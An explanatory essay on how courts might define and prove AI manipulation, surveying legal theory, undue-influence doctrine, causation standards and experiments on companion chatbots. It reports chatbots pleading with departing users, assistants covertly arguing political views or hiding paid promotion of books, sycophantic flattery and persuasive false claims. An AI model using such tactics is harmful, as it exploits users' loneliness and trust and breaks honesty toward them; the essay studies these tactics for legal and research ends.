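Courts in the disputes over religious recruiters and hidden messages could recognise a lie, but they had no settled definition of manipulation. A right against manipulation by AI will need such a definition so that judges can tell forbidden influence from ordinary influence.

Complaints about chatbots often combine four different things. The examples in the table involve companion chatbots, which companies design or market as friends, partners or confidants.

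| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Causing someone to hold a false belief | A chatbot tells a user that it is a licensed therapist. |
| Manipulation | Influencing someone by bypassing or exploiting their capacity to deliberate | A chatbot offers an expensive upgrade just after a user mentions crying, because sad users buy more. |
| Coercion | Leaving someone only one acceptable option | A chatbot threatens to send a user's secrets to his employer unless he renews his subscription. |
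| Dependency | Reliance that a person finds hard to reduce and that displaces other people or activities | A user talks to a chatbot every evening, stops seeing her friends and cannot cut down. |

The law already punishes many lies and threats, for example as fraud or extortion, so a new right would matter most where a company influences people without lying to or threatening them. Dependency is a result rather than a method, and people can come to depend on a chatbot that has never misled them or pressed them to stay.

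### Three definitions

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein broadly defines an influence as manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. This definition covers subliminal advertising but not a sign warning drivers about deer.

Without the word "sufficiently", the definition would cover a friend who describes an option in a cheerful voice, or a graphic campaign against texting while driving. But a judge couldn't tell from that word how much deliberation is enough. Officials might warn people that ignoring some advice will triple their chance of dying from heart disease, when the risk would rise only from one in 100,000 to three in 100,000. Sunstein thinks this true statement is mildly manipulative. He treats manipulation as a matter of degree, but a court must decide whether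 the defendant is liable.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation more narrowly, as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting their weaknesses. The influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily have noticed it. This definition includes deception as one kind of manipulation. It excludes persuasion and coercion because they happen in the open.

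The definition might not cover open emotional pressure. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who openly guilt-trip others have usually tried to hide the pressure and failed. Strictly speaking, such people have only attempted manipulation, because someone who notices the pressure can allow for it. A user can read every word of a chatbot's plea to stay, so the plea might not count as manipulation. It could still count, though, because she may not realise its purpose is to keep her paying. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper about an interface that exposes manipulative chatbots, uses a definition that requires covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user.

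A legal test based on secrecy might also be easy to evade. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires. A company could, for example, announce that its chatbot tries to keep users talking and then change nothing. Proof of manipulation also doesn't show how badly it affected someone. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that people can remain fully autonomous while someone manipulates them, so any loss of autonomy needs separate evidence.

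Computer scientists have tried to break the concept into parts that they could measure. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, identify four, and find a difficulty with each:

- Incentive: influencing people earns the system more reward during training. A system that recommends videos may do better if it makes its users more predictable. But a system may never act on an incentive, and it may also copy manipulative behaviour from its training data.
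- Intent: the system behaves as if it were reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Researchers do not agree on how to measure this.
- Covertness: the person does not know how the system is trying to change them. It is unclear what they would have to know, since few people understand how any AI system works.
- Harm: the influence leaves the person worse off. To establish this, someone must estimate how the person would have changed anyway and decide which changes are bad, which is contentious if the change is, say, a shift to the political left or right.

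Removing part of the definition also causes problems. If harm were not required, a program that taught mathematics would count as manipulative whenever it intentionally changed what students believed. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* points out that such a program would be useless if it did not change their beliefs.

### When no person chose the words

Sunstein counts influence as manipulation only if it is intentional, as do Susser and colleagues. That requirement is reasonable for human manipulators but less well suited to chatbots, because nobody at an AI company writes a chatbot's individual replies.

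One response is to look for intent in the system. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition inspired by criminal law, under which an AI system intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefited. A plaintiff would struggle to prove foresight, because a language model's expectations about the world are not written anywhere a court could inspect. Two chapters in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), edited by Jongepier and Klenk, suggest ways to avoid this problem. One proposes that we speak as if machines could manipulate people, even if they literally cannot. The other argues that manipulation can emerge when a system maximises engagement, without any individual intending it.

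But a plaintiff would sue the company, whose employees decide what to train for and which version to release. Suppose engineers test two versions of a chatbot, find that users stay longer with the one that pleads, and release that one. They chose the pleas for their effect, even though they did not write them. Carroll and colleagues cite an account of human manipulation that would fit this case, since it requires only that the manipulator pursue an aim and be reckless about the means. The account would be harder to apply to a company that never checked how its chatbot kept people talking, because that company seems careless rather than manipulative.

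The legal scholar Inyoung Cheong drops the requirement of intent altogether. Cheong (2024), in *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy*, defines AI manipulation as subtle and covert influence on a user's thoughts, decisions or beliefs without the user's full awareness. The definition has six elements:

- something about the user's beliefs, ideas, behaviour or decisions changes;
- the change comes mainly from interaction with an AI system;
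- the user is not fully aware of the influence or has not given informed consent to it;
- the influence works through subtle mechanisms, such as emotional responses or personalised content;
- it may build up gradually over repeated conversations;
- it can affect large numbers of people at once.

Cheong leaves out intent because many people shape what a chatbot does. Internet users write the text it learns from, a developer trains it, another company may adapt it, and the user's messages affect its replies. A bias can enter at any stage without anyone planning it.

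This definition describes the technology well but would make a poor legal rule. The change in the user can be slight and gradual, and hardly anyone is fully aware of what influences them. An assistant that had absorbed a political slant from its training data might count as manipulating millions of people, and so might one that made its users write more formally. Abraham and White's condition of justiciability requires a core of routine cases that judges can recognise, and it is hard to say what those would be here.

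### Manipulation as a business method

Psychologists had shown that people misjudge risks and prices in predictable ways. In two 1999 articles, the legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar argued that companies would exploit these mistakes, because any company that refused would lose business to competitors that exploited them. They called this market manipulation, and their main evidence came from the tobacco industry. On their account, a manager can do this by noticing that a package sells cigarettes, without understanding why. They concluded that manufacturers should pay for the harm their products cause even without proof of fault.

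Ryan Calo, another legal scholar, updated the theory for online commerce in 2014. A cigarette packet exploits weaknesses that most people share, but a company with detailed data can look for each customer's own weaknesses. Susser and colleagues quote Calo's warning that companies would learn to exploit the limits of each consumer's "ability to pursue his or her own self-interest". Cheong adds that people confide in conversational AI directly, whereas social media companies collect much of their data while people talk to one another. A company may therefore only need to read the conversation to learn what frightens or comforts a customer.

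If competition rewards manipulation, as this theory holds, lawmakers can target the business practice and its results instead of asking what anyone intended.

### Sunstein's case for starting with the worst practices

In *Manipulation As Theft* (2022), Sunstein argues that people have a moral right against manipulation, and that both Kantians and welfarists should accept it. For Kantians, manipulation is wrong for much the same reason as lying, because it deprives people of agency and insults their dignity. Welfarists, who judge conduct by how it affects people's lives, object that manipulation replaces a person's choice with that of an outsider, who usually knows less about that person's life. Sunstein had earlier argued that manipulators may well be serving their own interests, since someone who wants to help can normally offer information or reasons instead.

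The welfarist objection has exceptions, since a smoker who desperately wants to quit may be better off after some manipulation. Sunstein thinks the ethical case against manipulation is strongest when the manipulator is selfish and bypasses the other person's judgment.

Sunstein is much more cautious about a legal right, because manipulation is so common. It appears in car advertisements, election campaigns and families. One of his examples is a father who persuades his adult child to visit by mentioning the years he spent raising them and how little time he may have left. He thinks it would be "a bit inhuman" to try to eliminate this sort of thing. *The Right Not To Be Manipulated* (2025) identifies two dangers in a general legal right. It might be too vague for people to tell what it prohibits, and it might be overbroad, prohibiting conduct that should remain legal.

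Sunstein would therefore begin by banning the worst practices. He compares some of them to theft, since the manipulator takes something without real consent. His examples are hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money and time.

The economist Tyler Cowen questioned this approach in *Cass Sunstein on Liberalism and Rights in the Age of AI* (2025), an interview for his podcast. Cowen thought a hidden term was simply fraud, which is already illegal. Sunstein replied, "If the term is there, no fraud, just manipulation." He wanted customers to be able to get out of such contracts but would leave nearly all tweets alone.

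Cowen had a point, because a term placed where customers are unlikely to look is close to a lie. Sunstein starts with the kind of manipulation that most resembles wrongs the law already punishes. This is practical, but it would do little for someone who knew what a chatbot cost and kept paying because it sent messages begging her to stay.

In the same interview, Sunstein compared the right against manipulation to the right of privacy around 1900. He said no legal system had yet recognised such a right, although European Union law already bans some manipulative AI. The history of privacy partly supports his strategy, since New York's narrow ban on using people's portraits in advertising without permission came decades before a workable rule about gossip. But a list of banned practices would probably be as hard to extend to new facts as that statute was.

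### Freedom of thought

Other scholars want the broad principle now. A reviewer for Jotwell, where law professors recommend new scholarship, hoped that *Online Manipulation* (2018), also by Susser and colleagues, would provide the clarity needed for a "broad and sweeping kind of new law".

In *Manipulative Technologies, Privacy, and Free Speech Values*, Cheong asked whether the law protects people's freedom to form their own thoughts, and later argued for building that protection on the rights to privacy, freedom of expression and freedom of thought. Ordinary liability law depends on finding a culprit and a measurable loss after the harm has happened, and in cases of AI manipulation there may be neither. Privacy law also fits badly, because people willingly tell a chatbot about their lives so that it can respond, and a company can exploit that information while using it only for purposes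 they agreed to.

Judges have often praised freedom of thought. In 1942 Justice Murphy of the U.S. Supreme Court called it "absolute of its own nature" because he believed no government could control the inner workings of the mind. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court held that a state could not punish a man merely for possessing obscene material at home. It wrote that giving government "the power to control men's minds" was contrary to the Constitution.

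Both statements were about governments, and Cheong accepts that the First Amendment may even help private companies. In 2014 a federal judge in New York ruled that the amendment protected the Chinese company Baidu's choice of search results, after plaintiffs complained that Baidu had suppressed material about democracy in China.

Courts applying a right to freedom of thought would also have to distinguish a person's own thoughts from those someone else put there. Cheong mentions the idea that people think collectively and use others as sounding boards. If that is right, outside influence is a normal part of thinking, and courts would still need a test for when it goes too far. Cheong's practical proposals do not depend on such a test. They include professional ethics rules for developers and AI review boards modelled on the committees that approve research on human subjects.

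### How courts judge undue influence

The doctrine of undue influence already lets courts cancel a contract, gift or will that someone obtained through unfair pressure. A California appeals court described the signs of such pressure in *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966).

In June 1964 police arrested Donald Odorizzi, an elementary school teacher, on charges of homosexual activity. According to his complaint, he had gone 40 hours without sleep when the district superintendent and his school's principal came to his apartment. They said they wanted to help him, that he should resign immediately, and that there was no time to consult a lawyer. They told him the district would dismiss him and publicise the arrest if he refused. He signed a resignation. The criminal case collapsed the next month, but the district would not take him back, and he sued to undo his resignation.

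Justice Fleming, writing for the court, rejected most of Odorizzi's arguments. The threat was not duress, because the district had a legal right and even a duty to begin dismissal proceedings. The fraud claim failed because Odorizzi had not alleged that the officials knew their statements were false, or that he had justifiably relied on them. But undue influence requires neither a lie nor an unlawful threat. Fleming described it as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". It combines a person who is unusually susceptible, perhaps because of age, illness or distress, with excessive pressure from someone else. He listed seven common signs of excessive pressure:

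1. discussing the transaction at an unusual or inappropriate time;
2. completing it in an unusual place;
3. insisting that the person finish the business at once;
4. placing extreme emphasis on the bad consequences of delay;
5. using several persuaders against one person;
6. the absence of anyone to advise that person;
7. telling the person that there is no time to consult financial advisers or lawyers.

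A court does not need to find all seven. In one earlier case that Fleming cited, a real estate broker and four other people woke a woman at one in the morning and told her a land deal would fall through unless she signed that night. Ordinary salesmanship is not enough. Fleming wrote that a woman who buys a dress on impulse cannot cancel the sale just because the saleswoman "used all her wiles".

The seven signs make the question easier to answer than it was in the brainwashing cases. A court must still decide whether the pressure overcame the person's will, but it can start with facts such as who visited the apartment, when they came and what they said about lawyers. Fleming also did not require secrecy. Odorizzi knew exactly what the officials wanted, so if manipulation is defined as hidden influence, they might only have attempted to manipulate him.

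However, the doctrine undoes a transaction and does not normally compensate people for other harm. Fleming's court allowed Odorizzi to pursue his claim but did not decide whether his account was true.

### One subscriber and four legal claims

In a hypothetical case, an adult subscribes to a companion chatbot that pleads with her whenever she tries to leave. Over eight months she withdraws from her friends and spends $1,200, but she suffers no physical injury. Researchers have found real companion apps that respond to goodbyes with similar messages.

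**Fraud** would probably fail. She would have to show that the company knew a statement was false and meant her to rely on it, and that she justifiably did so and lost something as a result. "Please don't go" asserts no fact, and although "I will be miserable without you" does, a court would probably say that an adult who knows she is talking to software should not rely on it. She would also have trouble showing that anyone at the company knew about that sentence. Her claim would be stronger if the company had lied in its own advertising, for example by promising that the chatbot would encourage her to see friends when its staff had trained it to keep her talking.

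**Undue influence** fits the chatbot's pleas better, because she would not need to identify a lie. Loneliness or grief might have made her susceptible. The chatbot insisted that she stay, and as she lost touch with her friends, she had fewer people to advise her. But a court can use the doctrine only to cancel a transaction, and most of the pleas were about continuing a conversation. She would have a stronger claim if the chatbot had pleaded with her as she tried to end her subscription. If she paid $150 a month and first tried to cancel after two months, she could ask for the $900 she paid afterwards. The company would compare her to the woman with the dress and point out that she had months to reconsider.

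**Consumer-protection law**, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, is her best option. Regulators and state attorneys general do most of the enforcement. Under federal law, a practice can be unfair even if it involves no lie, as long as it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, the legal scholar Lauren Willis notes that most of these laws do not require intent either, although courts still treat it as important evidence. Records showing that the company tested the pleas and kept them because they worked could therefore help her.

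The company would reply that she could have closed the app, and that many users enjoy an affectionate chatbot. Willis also notes that courts often ask how a practice would affect a reasonable person, but a company can now aim a message at one individual at a particular moment. The plea that kept this woman talking might not have affected someone less lonely. She also could not sue under the federal statute, which only officials can enforce. But many state laws let consumers sue if they have lost money, so she could try to recover the part of the $1,200 that she spent because of the pleas.

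**Product liability** has the opposite strengths. She would allege a design defect, meaning that the product's design makes it unreasonably dangerous. She would not have to prove that anyone intended to manipulate her, and she could easily describe a safer design, namely the same chatbot without the pleas. But product liability generally covers physical injury and damage to property other than the product itself. Wasted money and loneliness are usually not enough, so her claim would probably fail even if a court accepted that a chatbot is a product.

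None of these claims is likely to compensate her for the lost friendships, unless a court treats the loss of autonomy as an injury in itself. A legislature that followed Sunstein's approach could instead ban the practice, for example by prohibiting companion chatbots from urging a user to stay once she says she wants to leave or cancel. The company's records would show whether it had complied, and nobody would have to decide whether the chatbot had overcome her will. The rule would need an exception for a chatbot that tries to keep a suicidal user talking until help arrives. It also would not cover a chatbot that starts urging her to stay ten minutes before she usually says goodnight.

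## What do experiments show AI systems doing to their users?

A plaintiff who blames a chatbot would have to show that it influenced her and that the influence hurt her. Researchers have tested for influence far more thoroughly than for harm.

### Chatbots that resist goodbyes

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how often chatbots plead with departing users in six of the most downloaded companion apps. An AI system posed as a user, exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye. The study collected 200 replies from each app.

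In five of the apps, the researchers classed 37.4% of the replies as emotionally manipulative, with rates ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, produced none. A defendant's lawyer would notice that the paper's abstract gives a figure of 43%, and that including Flourish lowers the average to about 31%. Two of the researchers sorted the replies themselves, and their most common category was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, which many people would also say to a departing friend.

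The researchers tested whether the tactics worked by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie and then send a goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, and people could leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how inclined they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages, on average | Further time, on average | Inclination to stop using the app (0–100) |
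|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye (worded differently in the two experiments) | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Jessie grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Jessie complains that the user has not answered | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |

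The paper's headline finding is that manipulative replies raised engagement by up to 14 times. That figure is for the number of messages people sent after the "one more thing" reply, and it is so large because hardly anyone answered a neutral goodbye. The same reply kept people in the conversation for about 80 seconds longer. Their ratings suggested that they stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

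People were more inclined to think that a company deserved to be sued if its chatbot begged users to stay or pretended to grab them. But the "one more thing" reply, which worked best, provoked no significant backlash, even though people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Companies that want to keep their customers therefore have a reason to stop the begging but keep using the "one more thing" reply. Public anger, which Abraham and White consider important to a new tort, may likewise be directed at the less effective tactics.

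These experiments are good evidence that the replies influenced people, since replies were randomly assigned. They are weak evidence of harm, because participants said goodbye on the researchers' instructions and the tactics delayed them by a minute or two. They also don't show what happens to someone who hears such pleas every night for months.

### Open persuasion

AI systems can also change people's opinions by arguing with them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with some of the best human persuaders the researchers could recruit. Nearly 7,000 people had text conversations, mostly about British policy questions, without being told whether their partner was human.

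The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They researched the topics in advance and could win up to £1,000. On average they moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more, and they beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI system raised it by about 21.

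The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they give. They answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held an AI system to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against the AI. Much of this influence would not count as manipulation under Sunstein's definition, because it gives people reasons to think about, and giving 21 pence more to a children's charity is not an injury.

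The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on donations about four and a half months after those conversations.

### Is hidden influence stronger?

An AI assistant that quietly argues for a cause would be a modern counterpart of subliminal advertising. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested one in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they instructed some participants' assistants to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. To avoid suspicion,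 the assistants were to do this only when the subject arose naturally. Other participants used an ordinary assistant for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of hidden argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect, but a more sensitive measure combining three questions detected a small shift. A single open conversation moved support by 21 points.

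The hidden arguments had less effect partly because they reached few people. The assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject. When it did come up, the assistant typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But even after Velez and colleagues adjusted for the people the arguments never reached, the hidden effect was only about a fifth of the open one.

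Timing probably also exaggerates the difference between the hidden and open effects. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, but many of the hidden arguments were days or weeks old. Among people who had given the assistant a chance to make a hidden argument within a day of the final survey, the adjusted hidden effect was about two-fifths of the open one. Those people were not a random group, so this comparison is less reliable, but it suggests that the effect depends on how recent an argument is as well as whether it is hidden.

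The need to stay hidden also limited how hard the assistant could push. Even though it was restrained, users were slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder might persuade more users, but more of them would notice the attempt.

Hidden influence worked much better when people were already asking for advice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 regular readers choose an e-book to keep, having secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people picked one. With a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61.2% did, and with a chatbot also instructed to hide the promotion, 40.7% did. Only about 15% of this last group reported noticing any bias.

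Concealment weakened persuasion in the bookshop too, but the chatbot's persuasion still had a large effect. Users had come for a recommendation and chose a book straight away, so the chatbot did not have to wait for a chance to persuade them. Even when the chatbot had no instruction to hide its purpose, fewer than one in four users reported any bias.

These results are evidence against the assumption that hidden influence is more powerful than open influence. A law that defines manipulation as requiring secrecy might therefore miss the most effective persuasion. Disclosure may not help much either. When Salvi and colleagues warned people about the promotion and labelled the sponsored books, 55.5% still chose one, not significantly fewer than without the warning.

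The readers were not obviously worse off. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so there is no reason to think they were worse than the others. They offered everyone a dollar instead of the book, both before and after revealing the experiment's purpose. Learning the purpose reduced the share who kept their book by only about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced active persuasion. A real company might promote whatever earned it the most money, which could cost customers more.

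### Loneliness and dependency

Companion chatbots can relieve loneliness in the short term. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants who talked to one every day for a week felt less lonely after their conversations than before them. The study's evidence for a longer-term benefit is less clear, since loneliness also declined gradually in the control group, perhaps because people found the daily check-ins supportive.

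*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial, in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the trial, but they also socialised slightly less. Because the trial had no group without a chatbot, either change could have come from the season or holidays rather than ChatGPT.

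The participants who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the study, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely and dependent they were at the start. But participants chose how long to chat, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, or people who were already becoming lonelier may have chatted more. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation, which had mixed effects. Participants told to discuss personal subjects became slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could talk about anything.

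Averages may also hide what happens to a few people. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a related analysis of more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges.

The best evidence that a design choice can create attachment comes from a British trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adjusted the internal workings of an AI model to make it act more or less eager for a relationship with the user. The warmest versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user, while the coldest were formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 adults to one version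 for four weeks of short weekday conversations.

The warm versions made people sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, each by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. Their appeal wore off over the month. Kirk and colleagues looked for people who grew more attached to the chatbot while liking it less, a pattern they regard as a sign of dependency. They estimated that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would develop this pattern. It is not a medical diagnosis, and it does not show that the chatbot displaced anything else in a person's life. Warmth had no discernible effect on loneliness, depression, anxiety or general well-being.

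Moderately warm versions produced more attachment than extremely warm ones. The researchers also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Newer models tended to be warmer, and the typical 2025 model approached the level of warmth that produced the most attachment. Companies often train models on people's reactions to single conversations, when warmth is most appealing, so models could become warmer without anyone intending to make users dependent.

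A company defending its chatbot could cite a smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), which compared three weeks with a companion chatbot to three weeks of word games. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on the 183 participants' loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming.

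In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by about a tenth of the normal variation between people. They also saw more people in person, and they were still less lonely two weeks after the break ended. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help instead of AI. Their mood and broader well-being did not measurably change.

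The result has two weaknesses. Everyone knew how long they had to go without AI, which could have affected their answers, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. If the result is right, it complicates a legal claim. Most of these people used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so an assistant may leave its users a little lonelier simply by being useful, which would be a harm without any manipulation or obvious wrongdoing by the company.

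The longest study of dependency, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), followed users of Character.AI, a popular companion service, for about a year. It linked sustained companionship with a chatbot to lower well-being, apparently because those users had less contact with other people. Only 439 of the 1,182 users surveyed answered the second survey, and the study did not assign people to use the service or avoid it. It therefore provides more evidence than the four-week trials about prolonged use, but less about what caused the decline.

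### Flattery and false claims

AI systems often give users undeserved agreement or praise, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more than a less flattering one and were more likely to want to use it again.

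*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some discussed their personal lives every other day with a model that affirmed their views, and others with a neutral model. At the end, the first group rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The first group did not spend less time with other people. The affirming model made people feel almost as well understood as their friends and family did, which may have made human company seem less special.

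This is closer to harm than a changed opinion is, but a fifth of a point is a small loss, and people seem to like what causes it. When Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people try unlabeled flattering, neutral and challenging models, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. A company could say it was giving customers what they wanted. Because the researchers told the models how to behave, the experiment measured the effects of flattery, not how often assistants now on the market flatter people.

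A court can check a false claim more easily than flattery, but the person who heard the claim may be a poor witness. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the factual claims in their policy conversations and found that false claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their conversation partner had lied. The AI systems varied widely in accuracy, and some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders. The researchers did not test whether anyone relied on a false claim and lost something as a result.

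### What no study yet shows

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes many ways these products might hurt people, such as by acting jealous of a user's friends or never giving a relationship a natural end. It presents most of these effects as hypotheses for others to test. It counts a person as harmed if they would have been better off without the companion, or with a more responsibly designed one.

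None of the experiments above answers that question for someone like the hypothetical subscriber. Researchers would have to give some people a companion that pleads and others the same companion without the pleas, then follow both groups for many months and compare how many friends and how much money each group lost. The randomised trials of loneliness and dependency lasted four weeks at most, and they mostly studied ordinary adults rather than children or people in a mental health crisis. Outcomes as rare as suicide would probably not show up in trials of one or two thousand people, and no ethics board would let researchers try to cause them. Even if a trial found a clear average effect, a plaintiff would still have to prove that she was one of the people affected.

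There is also little evidence for Calo's prediction that companies would find and exploit each customer's weaknesses. In the British trial, letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations made little difference to users' attachment to it. *Tailored to you* (2026), a five-day experiment with 992 people, did find that personalised models changed how people sought advice and shared information. But neither experiment tested a chatbot that used information about a person against their interests.

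AI companies are better placed than academics to fill some of these gaps. They can compare versions of a chatbot across far more users and for much longer, and they can see who pays, who tries to leave and who comes back.

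## Can a plaintiff prove that a design caused psychological harm?

An experiment can show that one version of a chatbot leaves more people lonely than another, but a court has to decide what caused one plaintiff's loneliness. The plaintiff may also have lost a job, moved to a new city or been depressed since school. Courts have faced this problem for decades in lawsuits over drugs and chemicals. The recent suits against social media companies show how courts handle it when the alleged cause is software and the injury is psychological.

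### General and specific causation

A plaintiff normally has to prove both general causation, which means that a product can cause a certain kind of harm, and specific causation, which means that it caused her own harm. Studies of large groups can establish that smoking causes lung cancer, but someone has to look at the plaintiff's own history to judge whether smoking explains her cancer.

Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees thousands of social media lawsuits in California's courts, explained the difference in *Social Media Cases* (2025), a Los Angeles Superior Court ruling on expert witnesses. An expert on general causation only has to show that a product can cause the harm in the population or some part of it, and does not have to rule out other causes or know anything about the plaintiff.

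The plaintiff must prove that the design more likely than not caused the harm, which means a probability above 50%. A regulator can act on evidence too weak for any victim to win a lawsuit. Tortini's *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014), a post on a lawyer's blog, quotes Judge Jack Weinstein's explanation that an agency may ban a toxic substance even if the probability that it causes harm is very low.

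California jurors decide whether the defendant's negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Under the state's standard jury instruction, this means a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. Conduct usually does not qualify if the same harm would have happened without it.

The "more likely than not" standard sets how sure the jurors must be, and the "substantial factor" standard sets how much the defendant must have contributed to the harm. If a teenager became depressed because of her parents' divorce, bullying at school and an app, she can win against the app's maker even if the divorce mattered more. But she has to persuade the jurors that the app probably made a real difference.

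### Turning a study into a probability

Some courts use a formula to get from a study of many people to a conclusion about one of them. It starts from the relative risk (RR), which is the rate of harm among people exposed to something divided by the rate among people who were not:

probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

Suppose that 10% of people who use a plain version of an app become compulsive users, and that a new design raises this to 14%. The relative risk is 14/10, or 1.4, and the probability of causation is 0.4/1.4, or about 29%. Out of every 100 people who use the new design, 14 become compulsive users, but ten of them would have done so anyway. Nobody can tell which four the design affected, so each of the 14 has a four in 14 chance of being one of them. All 14 would lose, because the probability must exceed 50%. A relative risk of exactly 2 gives a probability of exactly 50%,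 so the design would have to push the rate above 20%.

Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* lists many decisions that use this threshold, several of them about breast implants. In one, the court decided that a relative risk of 1.24 "was not worth serious consideration for proving causation". The question is less settled in Britain. Laleng and Feeny's *Law and Epidemiological Evidence* (2021) explains that the UK Supreme Court judges in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* differed over a "doubles-the-risk" test but did not reject it.

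The threshold makes liability all or nothing. If a million people used the app in the example, the new design would make 40,000 of them compulsive users, and the company would owe them nothing. If the relative risk were 2.1, all 210,000 compulsive users could win, although 100,000 of them would have become compulsive users anyway.

The formula also treats the plaintiff as an average user. A design with a small overall effect might raise the rate from 5% to 15% among children under 13. For a child of that age, the relative risk would be 3 and the probability 67%. For an adult whose harm had several other likely causes, the probability might be well below 29%.

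Another problem is that the formula counts extra cases, so it can miss people who would have become ill eventually but became ill sooner because of the product. According to Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015), both the federal reference manual on scientific evidence and the American Law Institute raise this objection. The blogger replies that researchers can calculate the relative risk separately for each period after exposure began. That works only if someone has followed users for long enough, and the randomised trials of chatbots have lasted weeks.

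Several causes may also have to combine before anyone becomes ill. An explanation of disease causation published by PBS gives the example of benzene, which causes leukaemia even though most people exposed to it stay healthy and some people get leukaemia without it. If an app harms only children who are already anxious, the anxiety and the app together cause each case, so it makes little sense to ask which one was responsible.

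Finally, the formula is only as reliable as the study behind it. Unhappy teenagers may use an app more because they are unhappy, which would inflate the relative risk. The formula also treats people as either ill or well, but psychological harm comes in degrees, so someone whose mild depression became severe would not count as a new case.
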